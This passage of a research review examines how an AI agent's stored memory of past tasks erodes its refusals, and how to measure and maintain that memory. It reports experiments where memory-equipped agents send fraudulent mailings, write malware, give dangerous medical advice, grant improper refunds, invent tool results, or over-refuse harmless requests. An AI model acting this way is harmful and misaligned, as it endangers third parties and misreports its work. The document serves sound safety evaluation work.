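# How retrieved past cases can erode an AI agent's refusals, and how to maintain its memory

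## How an agent's memory works as a case base

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents store records of finished tasks and look up similar ones when a new request comes in. This improves their work and costs far less than retraining the model, but it can also make them less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents carry out more harmful requests as they gather records of their past tasks, and *The Memory Trap* (2026) traces related failures to ordinary exchanges that involved no attacker.

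AI researchers have long studied how to store solved problems and reuse them, under the name case-based reasoning. The field goes back to Roger Schank's work on human memory in the early 1980s. The first case-based system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of a former US Secretary of State. People who ran such systems for years found that a store of cases can deteriorate, and they developed methods for maintaining it. Those methods are the obvious place to look for help with agents that stop refusing.

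### Refusals and weights

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a system that uses one or more language models to perform complex tasks through interaction, reasoning and decision making, often with outside tools or a memory. The model supplies the judgement, including the decision to refuse a request.

A refusal is an answer in which the agent declines a request, usually with a reason. Developers train models to refuse by showing them harmful requests with answers that decline them, or by rewarding them for declining. Training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text) until declining becomes the likely answer, and the weights then stay fixed. Some companies also put separate filters around the model, but the refusal itself is a tendency in the weights, not a rule that other software enforces. How strongly this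 tendency shows depends on all the text the model receives, not just the request.

If the same model refuses a request in January but carries it out in June, and its weights, tools and standing instructions haven't changed, the first thing to check is the rest of its input. In an agent with a memory, most of that comes from the memory.

### The memory loop

A small charity, for example, uses a web agent for office work. Over a year, the agent has sent forty bulk mailings of newsletters, invitations and membership reminders, all of them legitimate and successfully delivered. Then somebody asks it to send a mailing in the name of a bank, telling recipients to confirm their account details. This is plainly fraud, and the same model without a memory would normally refuse.

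When the agent finishes sending a newsletter, it has a full trace of the job: the request, what appeared on the screen, and each action it took. A language model, often the agent's own, condenses the trace into a case, which might read: open the mailing tool, load the recipient list, paste the message, fill in the sender's name, send, check the delivery report. The agent adds the case to its memory, M. Some systems skip the condensing and store the whole trace. When a new request x arrives, a retrieval program turns x into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, compares it with the same kind of list for each stored case, and picks the few closest cases, written M(x). The model then answers from the request and these cases together, written [x; M(x)].

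In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the last step as drawing a response from a fixed base model, given the input and the retrieved context. To isolate the memory's contribution, they compare this with the same model when the retrieved context is empty.

For the bank mailing, the closest cases are the newsletters, because both tasks involve sending a message to a list under a sender's name. Whether the sender has a right to that name has little effect on the match. The model therefore receives the fraudulent request alongside several accounts of how it sent similar mailings successfully. None of them contains a statement that impersonation is acceptable, and the model can still decline. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes what such systems retrieve as an input to a model "that still decides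 each step".

Zhou and colleagues give a formula that makes the mechanism easier to see. For a task s, an action a and a memory M, the agent's behaviour is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over all cases c in M.

Here μ is the chance that the retriever picks case c, and p is the chance that the model, with its weights fixed, takes action a after reading the task and that case. As an invented example, suppose the model declines the bank mailing 95% of the time after reading a case about a scam it once turned down, and 70% of the time after reading a newsletter case. If the retriever picks each kind half the time, the agent declines in 82.5% of attempts. If newsletter cases accumulate until the retriever picks one 90% of the time, the agent declines in 72.5% of attempts, even though the model has not changed.

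The formula also separates two possible causes of eroded refusals, which are the retriever's choice of case and the influence a given case has on the model (p). Maintaining the memory M can change which cases are available and how they read, but not how easily the model is influenced by what it reads. If most of the damage comes from p, maintaining M will help only to a limited extent.

### The four steps of case-based reasoning

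*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), the standard account of the older method, describes it as a cycle of four steps. The agent's loop is nearly the same but starts at a different point. The last column below assumes that the agent gives in and sends the bank mailing.

| Step | In case-based reasoning | In an agent with a memory | In the mailing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Find the most similar past case or cases | Select M(x) from M | Three newsletters come back |
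| Reuse | Carry the old solution over, adapting it where the problems differ | The model plans from [x; M(x)] | The agent follows the newsletter steps with the bank as sender |
| Revise | Test the solution and repair it if it fails | A judge or a score marks the run as success or failure | The delivery report looks good: success |
| Retain | Keep what is likely to be useful later | Distil a case and add it to M | An impersonation joins the forty newsletters as one more success |

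Agents match the case-based reasoning cycle least closely at its third step, revision. For Aamodt and Plaza, revising means testing the solution in the real world or having a teacher evaluate it, then repairing it if it fails. One of their examples is CHEF, a program that invents recipes. It ran each recipe through a simulation, worked out why a bad one had failed, repaired it, and kept a memory of failures to predict later ones. They also point out that results can be slow to arrive (a medical treatment can take months to show its effect) and that a case stored in the meantime needs to be marked as not yet evaluated. Agents do much less revision. Zhou and colleagues combine reuse and revision in one call to the language model, and the action is evaluated only by a reward that comes afterward, which is too late if the action was sending a fraudulent mailing.

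Even the fuller version of this step checks only whether a solution works, not whether anyone should be solving the problem. Early case-based reasoning did have a place for refusals, though. One of Aamodt and Plaza's opening examples is a financial consultant who remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing a loan. The refusal is the solution in that case, so the system can store and retrieve it like any other. The equivalent for an agent is a refusal case, which records a request that the agent declined and why. An execution case records how the agent carried out a task.

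Aamodt and Plaza also say that general knowledge supports the whole cycle, with an influence that can range from very weak to very strong. General knowledge is what a system has apart from its cases, such as a model of anatomy in a program that diagnoses patients. In an agent, the weights fill this role, and they include the trained habit of refusing. Safety drift, a decline in an agent's safety behaviour as its memory grows, then looks like specific cases gaining influence relative to general knowledge.

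### What three systems store

What a memory does to refusals will depend on what goes into it, and systems differ a good deal on this.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores workflows, each with a short description of a goal and a series of steps. Each step holds a description of the screen, the agent's reasoning and the action. The model that distils the workflows is prompted to remove particulars, so "dry cat food" becomes a placeholder for any product name. Workflows can also build on earlier ones. For example, after learning to find a place by its name, the agent learned to get the place's zip code. When the system runs on live tasks, a judge model labels each attempt, and only those it labels successful become workflows. On WebArena, a benchmark that uses realistic websites, the agent solved 35.5% of tasks, against 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous agent.

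The charity's forty newsletters were harmless because the charity sent them to its own members. Replacing the sender, recipients and message with placeholders removes that information, so the resulting workflow fits the bank mailing as well as it fits a newsletter.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from past tasks. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content, and one task can yield up to three. Unlike Agent Workflow Memory, it also learns from failures. The model explains why a successful run worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. By default, the system retrieves the lessons from the single most similar past task and puts them into the system prompt, the part of the input that normally carries the developer's instructions. It asks the model to discuss at each step whether to use them. The system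 adds new lessons without pruning old ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, success on WebArena rose from 40.5% without memory to 48.8% with it. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised success from 46.5% to 49.7%.

A system that learns from failures may be no better at preserving refusals. The judge is instructed to assess only whether the agent completed the task, so it would presumably count a declined mailing as a failure. The model would then be prompted to distill a lesson about how to prevent such failures in future. Ouyang and colleagues tested ordinary web and software tasks, so their results don't show what lesson the model would draw from a refusal.

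Memento, the system of Zhou and colleagues, stores only a state, an action and a reward for each case. In practice these are the task, the plan, and a 1 or 0 for whether it succeeded. The system stores both successes and failures, and adds the retrieved cases to the prompt along with the new task. It can retrieve cases by similarity alone, or it can train a small network to predict which cases will help the current task succeed and retrieve those with the highest scores. On kinds of task it had not met before, the case memory added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. Memento could record that it declined the bank mailing, but it has no separate field for the reason, which would have to go inside the plan. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) proposes a fuller format, with the problem, the solution, the outcome, and extra data such as the time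 and where the case came from.

### How a case base goes bad

Case-base maintenance means adding, editing and deleting cases so that the system keeps performing well. Wilson and Leake (2001), in *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners*, define it as a set of policies for revising a case base's organisation or contents to help future reasoning "for a particular set of performance objectives". The objectives they list are speed, the quality of solutions, and competence, which is the range of problems the system can solve. They don't list refusing the right requests, and a policy that serves all three objectives could still make an agent worse at refusing them.

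They also note that most systems at the time stored every new case without analysing it first. Agents still work this way. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, points out that Memento retains every incoming case without a quality filter, although the Memento paper acknowledges the classic "swamping problem", where searching a large memory takes more effort than its cases are worth.

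Two kinds of decay have a long history in this literature. The first is redundancy, where many cases are nearly identical. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers 2nd Edition (with Python examples)* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) surveys methods that label a new item by its closest known neighbours. It describes redundant cases as those that add nothing to competence, typically ones deep inside a cluster of their own kind. Thirty-nine of the forty newsletters probably qualify. In older systems, redundancy mainly took up storage and slowed retrieval. An agent may have a different problem. If it retrieves three cases, three copies of the same newsletter can take all the places and exclude a relevant refusal case that ranks fourth.

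The other is noise, meaning cases that are wrong or misleading. Judges often create noise by marking a failed run as a success. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the judge that Ouyang and colleagues used was right 72.7% of the time. Task success barely fell when they simulated judges between 70% and 90% accurate, but that result may not hold for refusals. A case can also mislead without containing any error. "Use whatever sender name the user gives" was good advice for all forty newsletters but is terrible advice for the bank mailing. Removing noise is risky too, because an exceptional case can be indistinguishable from a noisy one, as Cunningham and Delany explain. A lone refusal among forty completed mailings is such an exception and could be removed by mistake.

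Skew, meaning a memory in which frequent successes crowd out everything else, is an inference from how the older literature values cases, whereas the other two categories are established. Wilson and Leake describe records of how often a case has been used successfully, a policy that removes cases nobody has retrieved before a time limit, and a proposal to consult the "hot spots" of frequent problems first while archiving less useful cases. All of these favour cases that come up often, which is sensible for a help desk. But an agent may see one fraudulent request in a thousand, and the case that shows how to decline it looks nearly worthless by any measure that counts use.

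Skew is also easy to confuse with redundancy. Suppose the charity's agent had done forty different jobs, such as sending a newsletter, booking a hall and filing a tax form, and had never declined a request. No two cases would be alike and none would be wrong, so removing duplicates and errors would still leave a memory of forty completed requests with no refusals.

That leaves two questions. Do redundancy, noise and skew explain why agents refuse less as their memory grows? And do the matching remedies (thinning out near-copies, keeping bad cases out and reserving room for rare ones) preserve the refusals the model learned in training?

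## How to measure whether memory lowers refusals

Both questions assume that memory lowers refusals, which is hard to establish. Even if an agent does more harmful things each month over a year, memory may not be the cause, because the material it handles may also have changed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on the mailbox of one Enron employee, with 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was heading for collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

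The agents with a memory did commit more violations on such streams, so the comparison has some value. But the gap between the two curves reflects both the growing memory and changes in the requests that arrive. Similarly, if fraudsters discover the charity's agent in the autumn, it will carry out more fraudulent requests then, even if it declines the same share of them as before. A fair test has to give the same requests to the agent with its January memory and with its June memory.

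### The snapshot protocol

Al-Tawaha and colleagues do this in five steps.

1. Start with an empty memory and let the agent work through the first ℓ interactions of a stream of tasks, storing records as it normally would.
2. Freeze the memory. This frozen copy is a snapshot.
3. Put a fixed set of test requests, the probe set, to the agent. The agent can read the snapshot but can't write to it, so no probe affects a later one.
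4. Put each probe to the same model, with the same settings and nothing retrieved.
5. Count a violation only if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.

They then repeat this with a larger ℓ. The probes, the model and the settings stay the same, so only the memory differs between snapshots.

Let U(x, ℓ) be 1 if probe x meets all the conditions in step 5 at snapshot ℓ, and 0 otherwise. The memory-induced violation rate is the average over the probe set T:

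q(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ U(x, ℓ), summed over all probes x in T.

If 12 of 40 probes meet the conditions, q(ℓ) is 0.3. With an empty memory, q is zero by definition because there are no records to match. A rise from zero to the first snapshot is therefore weak evidence of a trend, and the later snapshots matter more.

*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) applies this design to ordinary task accuracy rather than safety, using 805 snapshots from 154 memory-building runs and a no-memory baseline with the same model and environment. The snapshots are public, so researchers could load some of them into an agent and test it with harmful requests, without building new memories.

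### What Al-Tawaha and colleagues found

Their office assistants handled invented email for a medical practice and a university registrar (about 4,000 messages each), as well as real Enron mailboxes. The researchers took a snapshot every 200 interactions and ran 40 probes on each. On the invented streams, memories that search the agent's whole history by meaning reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, while one that keeps only recent items mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but rose in the same way.

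A rise like this could come from the amount of stored material or from the order in which it arrived. To test whether order was responsible, the researchers shuffled the stream before building the memory. The rise remained largely intact when they shuffled blocks of 50 interactions. It also persisted when they shuffled every interaction individually, although the rate dropped substantially for a memory that arranges its records in a tree. These results suggest that content matters more than order.

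The reported violation rates are too high in absolute terms. One of the two probe sets consists of harmless requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run. A randomly chosen set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge, a language model, also flagged too many violations. A human checked 161 of the memory-induced violations it reported and confirmed only 81, though the judge had missed none. The true rates could be about half of those reported.

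At least one kind of judge error may become more common as the memory grows. The judge sometimes treated a person's own data, returned to that same person, as a leak. It can only make this mistake once the memory contains data about that person, which is more likely with a larger memory. This casts doubt on Al-Tawaha and colleagues' argument that the trend holds because the judge's errors don't depend on the size of the memory.

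Their experiment with file-based agents avoids the problem because it needs no judge. The agents ran on OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms for agents that work on a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers planted unique strings as passwords and counted a violation whenever one appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls. For each of 20 routine jobs, the memory held a note the agent had written about how to do the job, and following it uncritically could expose a password. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated, harmless developer conversations.

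Violations rose with the amount of surrounding text in all seven combinations of model and platform. If the text made no difference, and rises and falls were equally likely, seven independent combinations would all rise in only one of 128 experiments. These seven shared probes and filler text, so they weren't independent, but their agreement is still hard to attribute to chance. Differences between the platforms are less certain. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw and reached 0.30 on SecLaw, a difference of only four probes in 20.

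None of this measures lost refusals. Most of the violations in the office experiments were leaks and unauthorised commitments. Among the human-checked responses with memory, 62 broke confidentiality and 64 exceeded the agent's authority, while 40 contradicted known facts and 16 were inappropriate in tone or content. In one case, a student asked the registrar's assistant to confirm a course waiver, and the agent declared it "FULLY APPROVED" based on an old email. The request was legitimate, so the agent had no reason to refuse it, but it should have checked before answering. The same protocol can be used with harmful requests, but a q of 0.3 doesn't mean that an agent will lose 30% of its refusals.

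### Why the baseline must be the same agent

Skipping step 4 and comparing the agent's refusal rate with its model's rate as a chatbot would wrongly attribute to memory the drop in refusals that the tools had already caused.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent with tools. Without any memory, it refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find the cause, they measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the tool specifications (structured descriptions of what each tool does and how to call it) weakened that separation more than adding any other part of the agent's input. Padding the chatbot's input to the same length had a much smaller effect.

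Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in eight open models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools than in plain conversation. A system prompt encouraging tool use, with no tools attached, changed refusal rates little. The drop began when the model could see the tools, even if it was instructed to answer in conversation. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%. Pan and colleagues, using different requests and prompts, measured a refusal rate of 58% for the same model as a chatbot, so a baseline borrowed from another study can be badly wrong.

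The effect is smaller in frontier models but doesn't disappear. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that read images and text. Access to tools raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. In one check, they replaced a zoom tool with a fake that returned the original image. The failure rate barely changed (34.0% against 34.2%), which suggests that calling a tool matters more than what the tool returns.

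Looking things up on the web also lowers refusals. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave models access to Wikipedia or the open web. GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of a set of harmful web tasks without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the open web, depending on the software around the model. For a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline in refusals, and retrieving many more added little.

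That last result complicates measurement, because an agent may refuse less as soon as it retrieves anything at all. Comparing a snapshot of the memory with the no-memory baseline shows whether memory lowers refusals, and comparing an early snapshot with a late one shows whether refusals fall further as the memory grows. Suppose the charity's agent declines 90% of harmful probes without memory, 80% with fifty stored cases and still 80% with two thousand. Memory has lowered its refusals, but there is no sign of drift as the memory grew. Replacing the cases with irrelevant text of the same length, as a further control, can help separate the effect of their content from the effect of a longer input.

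The baseline agent therefore needs the same model, tools, tool descriptions, system prompt and sampling settings, with only the retrieved cases missing. It also needs to refuse often enough for a drop to be measurable. If it declines only 3% of harmful requests, its refusal rate can hardly fall, and any memory would look harmless. One solution is to keep only the probes that the baseline agent declines. The tester should then run the baseline again on those probes, because the agent declined some of them by chance and will comply with a few on a second attempt, even without memory.

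### Adapting the protocol to refusals

The test also needs a probe set of harmless requests that look like the harmful ones, because an agent that declines everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* reports that stored refusals slowed the decline in safety but also made agents turn down harmless requests.

AgentHarm offers a model for this, with 176 harmful requests and 176 harmless ones that involve similar tasks and tools. Pan and colleagues made their own pairs by having a language model rewrite 400 harmful requests just enough to make them harmless, then checked the results by hand. For the charity, the harmful probe might ask for the fraudulent bank mailing, and its lookalike might ask for a mailing in the charity's own name that warns members about such emails. The two requests share much of their wording,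 so the agent will probably retrieve mostly the same newsletters for both.

Testing the agent on both harmful and harmless requests separates changes that would look the same on one set alone. If refusals fall on both sets, the agent has become more willing to act in general. If they fall only on the harmful set, it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If they rise on both, it has become more cautious and is wrongly refusing more harmless requests.

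The harmful probes have to be harmful whatever the memory contains. Guo, Guo and colleagues found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that harmless personal memories can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. But sometimes a memory does make a request legitimate. If the charity's records show that a local bank sponsors its events and has approved a joint invitation, sending that invitation under the bank's name is fine. If a probe's right answer depends on such records, the test would count good use of memory as a lost refusal.

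Scoring needs care too, because an agent can fail to do harm without refusing. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) classified what models wrote and also automatically checked their tool calls against 20 forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that five models refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden action once tools were available. One of the models, Command R 7B, had a low overall rate of unsafe calls largely because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

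Memory makes this distinction more important. Without memory, the charity's agent might try to send the fraudulent mailing but fail to use the mailing tool correctly. With forty newsletters to guide it, it succeeds. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the agent carries out) has gone up, but the agent refuses no less often, because it didn't refuse without memory either. A tester should record whether the agent declined, succeeded, or tried and failed, and report refusals and attack success separately.

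Al-Tawaha and colleagues could match a leaked detail to the record it came from, but that part of the original protocol doesn't transfer, because an agent can send the bank mailing without copying anything from a newsletter. Without that check, chance becomes a bigger problem. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small models, repeating each prompt with five random seeds at several temperatures (the temperature sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts received different verdicts across the five runs. At temperature 1, about 13% to 24% did. Some of this variation came from the judge.

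Counting only lost refusals, as q counts only new violations, would then find damage where there is none. Take an agent that declines every probe with probability 0.9, with or without memory. By chance alone, it will decline without memory and comply with memory on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the probes. It will also do the reverse on 9%. The two cancel, so the measure for refusals should include both:

d(ℓ) = (refusals lost − refusals gained) / number of probes.

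The difference d is the refusal rate without memory minus the refusal rate with it. A positive d on the harmful set means memory has lowered refusals, and a negative d on the harmless set means memory has caused over-refusal.

### How many probes it takes

Forty probes are too few for most of these purposes. A rate of 0.3 on 40 probes has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 0.072, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.44.

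That interval is only approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the central limit theorem, like this one, when a test has fewer than a few hundred datapoints. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is similar here, running from 0.18 to 0.45. The choice matters more near 0% or 100%, where refusal rates often lie. If an agent declines all 40 probes, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

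A fall in refusals from 95% to 90% sounds small, but it means that twice as many harmful requests get past the agent. To detect it with separate probes for each condition, the number needed per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size if it is real. AgentHarm has 176 harmful requests, well short of the number needed.

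Using the same probes in both conditions reduces the number of probes needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for this case, which replaces the middle bracket with the variance of the paired difference. That variance is the share of probes whose outcome changes, minus the square of the net fall in the refusal rate. If memory removes refusals on 7% of probes and adds them on 2%, the variance is 0.09 − 0.0025 = 0.0875, and about 275 probes are enough. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15. Pairing helps less if many outcomes change at random between runs.

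Suppose the charity puts 200 harmful probes to its agent and gets these invented results, with any attempt to carry out the request counted as compliance:

| | Declines with memory | Complies with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Declines without memory | 176 | 14 |
| Complies without memory | 3 | 7 |

The refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 89.5%. The 183 probes with the same outcome both times don't show which way memory pushes the agent, so the test uses only the 17 that changed. If memory had no effect, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3, in either direction, is

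p = 2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680) / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.013.

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 17 tosses. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. If the charity ran an exact test on the same totals but ignored the pairing, it would get a p of about 0.06 and might wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. The size of the effect is still quite uncertain, with a 95% interval for the fall of about 1.5 to 9.5 points.

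Running each probe several times reduces the noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% at temperature 1. Repeats don't replace new probes, because five runs of 40 probes still cover only 40 requests. The analysis should average each probe's runs before comparing conditions.

Rewording the same requests also adds limited information. If the 200 probes are really 50 requests in four wordings each, and the changes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 105, independent probes. Kotawala shows that accounting for related questions can change conclusions. On one leaderboard, four of nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to resolve, and correcting for questions on the same subject raised that number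 to six. Testing many snapshots also requires a stricter threshold, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

All 200 probes in the charity's test ran against the same frozen memory, so the p-value of 0.013 is evidence about that memory only. Another charity's agent running the same software would accumulate different cases and might lose more refusals or none. To show that a memory design erodes refusals in general, researchers need to build several memories from different streams of tasks and treat each memory as one observation, however many probes they run on it.

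## What experiments show about refusals as experience accumulates

The most direct evidence that memory lowers refusals comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its own attempts at programming problems. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open coding model. After three rounds of practice on 50 ordinary software problems, the share it could solve rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave it the 160 requests for malicious software in the RedCode-Gen benchmark. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory but only 54.4% with the memory in its prompt, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

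Refusals fell by 72, from 159 to 87, but successful attacks rose by only 32, from 1 to 33. In the other 40 answers the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the ASR alone misses more than half of the lost refusals. Most of these 40 were presumably attempts that fell short, since the judge, GPT-4o, had intermediate scores for code that was irrelevant, incomplete or of poor quality.

Sampling error can't explain a fall of this size, since the 95% interval for the later refusal rate runs from about 47% to 62%. Shao and colleagues also saw a large drop with a different model and memory system. When Qwen2.5-72B used a memory built on short programming exercises, its refusal rate on the same requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and its ASR rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

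The cause is harder to establish. With SE-Agent, the prompt without memory was one sentence telling the model it was a helpful coding assistant. The prompt with memory was much longer, and it added the strategies and an instruction that the model could use past successes to help complete the current task. Any of these three differences could have lowered refusals. The wording matters at least somewhat, because adding a warning that the memories were only for reference restored some of the lost refusals. All 160 requests also used the same memory, so the result doesn't show how much the loss would vary between memories.

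### Learning from ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when past ratings favour a bad decision. They wrote 40 cases by hand, ten each for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a new request, three past successes, three past failures, and a list of how often each possible action had succeeded.

In customer service, for example, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time, while explaining the policy had succeeded 2% of the time. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded their most recent order. In medicine, earlier users had left furious reviews after going to the emergency room for a false alarm. When a new user reported a bullet wound in the chest, the same model recommended rest, water and deep breathing.

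None of the seven models made such choices without a memory. With a memory, unsafe answers ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges also checked the answers from this run and disagreed with the model judge on at most two per model.

These numbers show how strongly a model can follow misleading cases, but not how often real memories contain them. The researchers designed the records so that the harmful action always looked best, and the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. Most of the examples also have little to do with refusals, because the requests are legitimate, such as a question about exchanges or a plea for medical help. In one example that did call for a refusal, a user wanted to steal from their grandmother's retirement account to invest in a cryptocurrency. Claude Sonnet 4 declined, noting that the successful investors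 in its memory had used their own money. It gave no unsafe answers in finance, but all ten of its customer service answers were unsafe. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training more strongly, although Gemini's advice to the shooting victim shows that this doesn't always happen.

Researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B to see whether an agent could pick up a bad habit by itself. The agent stored each exchange with its rating, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

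The refund is a plausible cause, but this was one run with ten queries at each check, and the agent stored other exchanges in the same ten rounds. Deleting the refund from the round-60 memory and repeating the queries would test the explanation. If it is right, many good results in a row are only weak evidence that the next will be good. The charity's agent could pass its safety checks every month until one well-received mailing changed how it handles later ones.

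Another of their experiments tested whether agents stop when their tools don't work. They gave agents 30 such tasks, with and without about 1,300 plans from the public memory of Memento, the system of Zhou and colleagues. With the memory, Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 22 tasks, up from 19, and GPT-4.1 did so in 21, up from 18. A difference of three tasks is too small to show much.

### Seven models with harmless memories

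In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Weixiang Zhao and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, using seven models and memories built only from harmless tasks. They built the memories with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores successful procedures with the specific details removed. The procedures came from 812 tasks on WebArena's realistic websites for web agents, and from 269 chores for household agents, which plan actions in a simulated home. The researchers then froze each memory and gave the agents harmful tasks, retrieving the three closest cases at each step.

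Two of the three sets of harmful tasks were for web agents: BrowserART, with 100 tasks such as fraud and hacking, and the web part of Agent-SafetyBench, with 657. The third was 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent before and after the agent gained a memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench |
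|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 results got worse. Zhao and colleagues report each change as a relative percentage. On BrowserART, they list GPT-4o's rise as 35.1% and Claude's as 35.3%, although GPT-4o carried out 13 more of the 100 tasks and Claude only six more. In percentage points, the average rise was about 12 on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench.

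The results differed between the two web benchmarks even though the agents' experience came from the same 812 tasks in both. One possible reason, which Zhao and colleagues didn't test, is that BrowserART's tasks take place in a browser, much like WebArena's, so the retrieved procedures fit them better. That would match the charity's problem, where the newsletter procedure is dangerous because it is so useful for the bank mailing.

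### What happens as the memory grows

The frozen memories show how having experience affects refusals, but not how refusals change as experience accumulates. To measure that change, Zhao and colleagues used ReasoningBank, which distils lessons after every task. As the memory grew, they repeated the tests with harmful requests, every 20 tasks for the household agents and every ten for the web agents.

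ASR rose sharply at first and then mostly levelled off. None of the seven models returned to its starting ASR. In a longer run, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless web tasks, and its ASR on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

Most of the damage seems to come with the first lessons, and several hundred more add little, although Zhao and colleagues describe this as continued decline. Three percentage points on 657 tasks is about 20 extra harmful tasks, and the same model had already reached 54.2% with a frozen Agent Workflow Memory. The agent reads only a few lessons at a time, however many it has stored. A larger memory can change which lessons the retriever picks, but once it holds a few general lessons about finishing tasks, further ones may be much the same. Retrieving more lessons at once did make these agents less safe.

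Al-Tawaha and colleagues saw violations keep rising as the memory grew, which may seem to conflict with this, but most of the violations they counted were leaks and unauthorised commitments. Every stored email gives an agent another record it could leak, whereas one persuasive case may be enough to make it stop refusing.

If the charity's agent behaves like these, much of the loss would appear within the first few dozen tasks, so a check at the end of the first year could come far too late.

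### Ruling out prompt length

Retrieved lessons make the prompt longer, and models often perform worse on long prompts whatever the text contains. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the lessons' content, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and had GPT-4o expand the system instructions to the same average length by elaborating on them.

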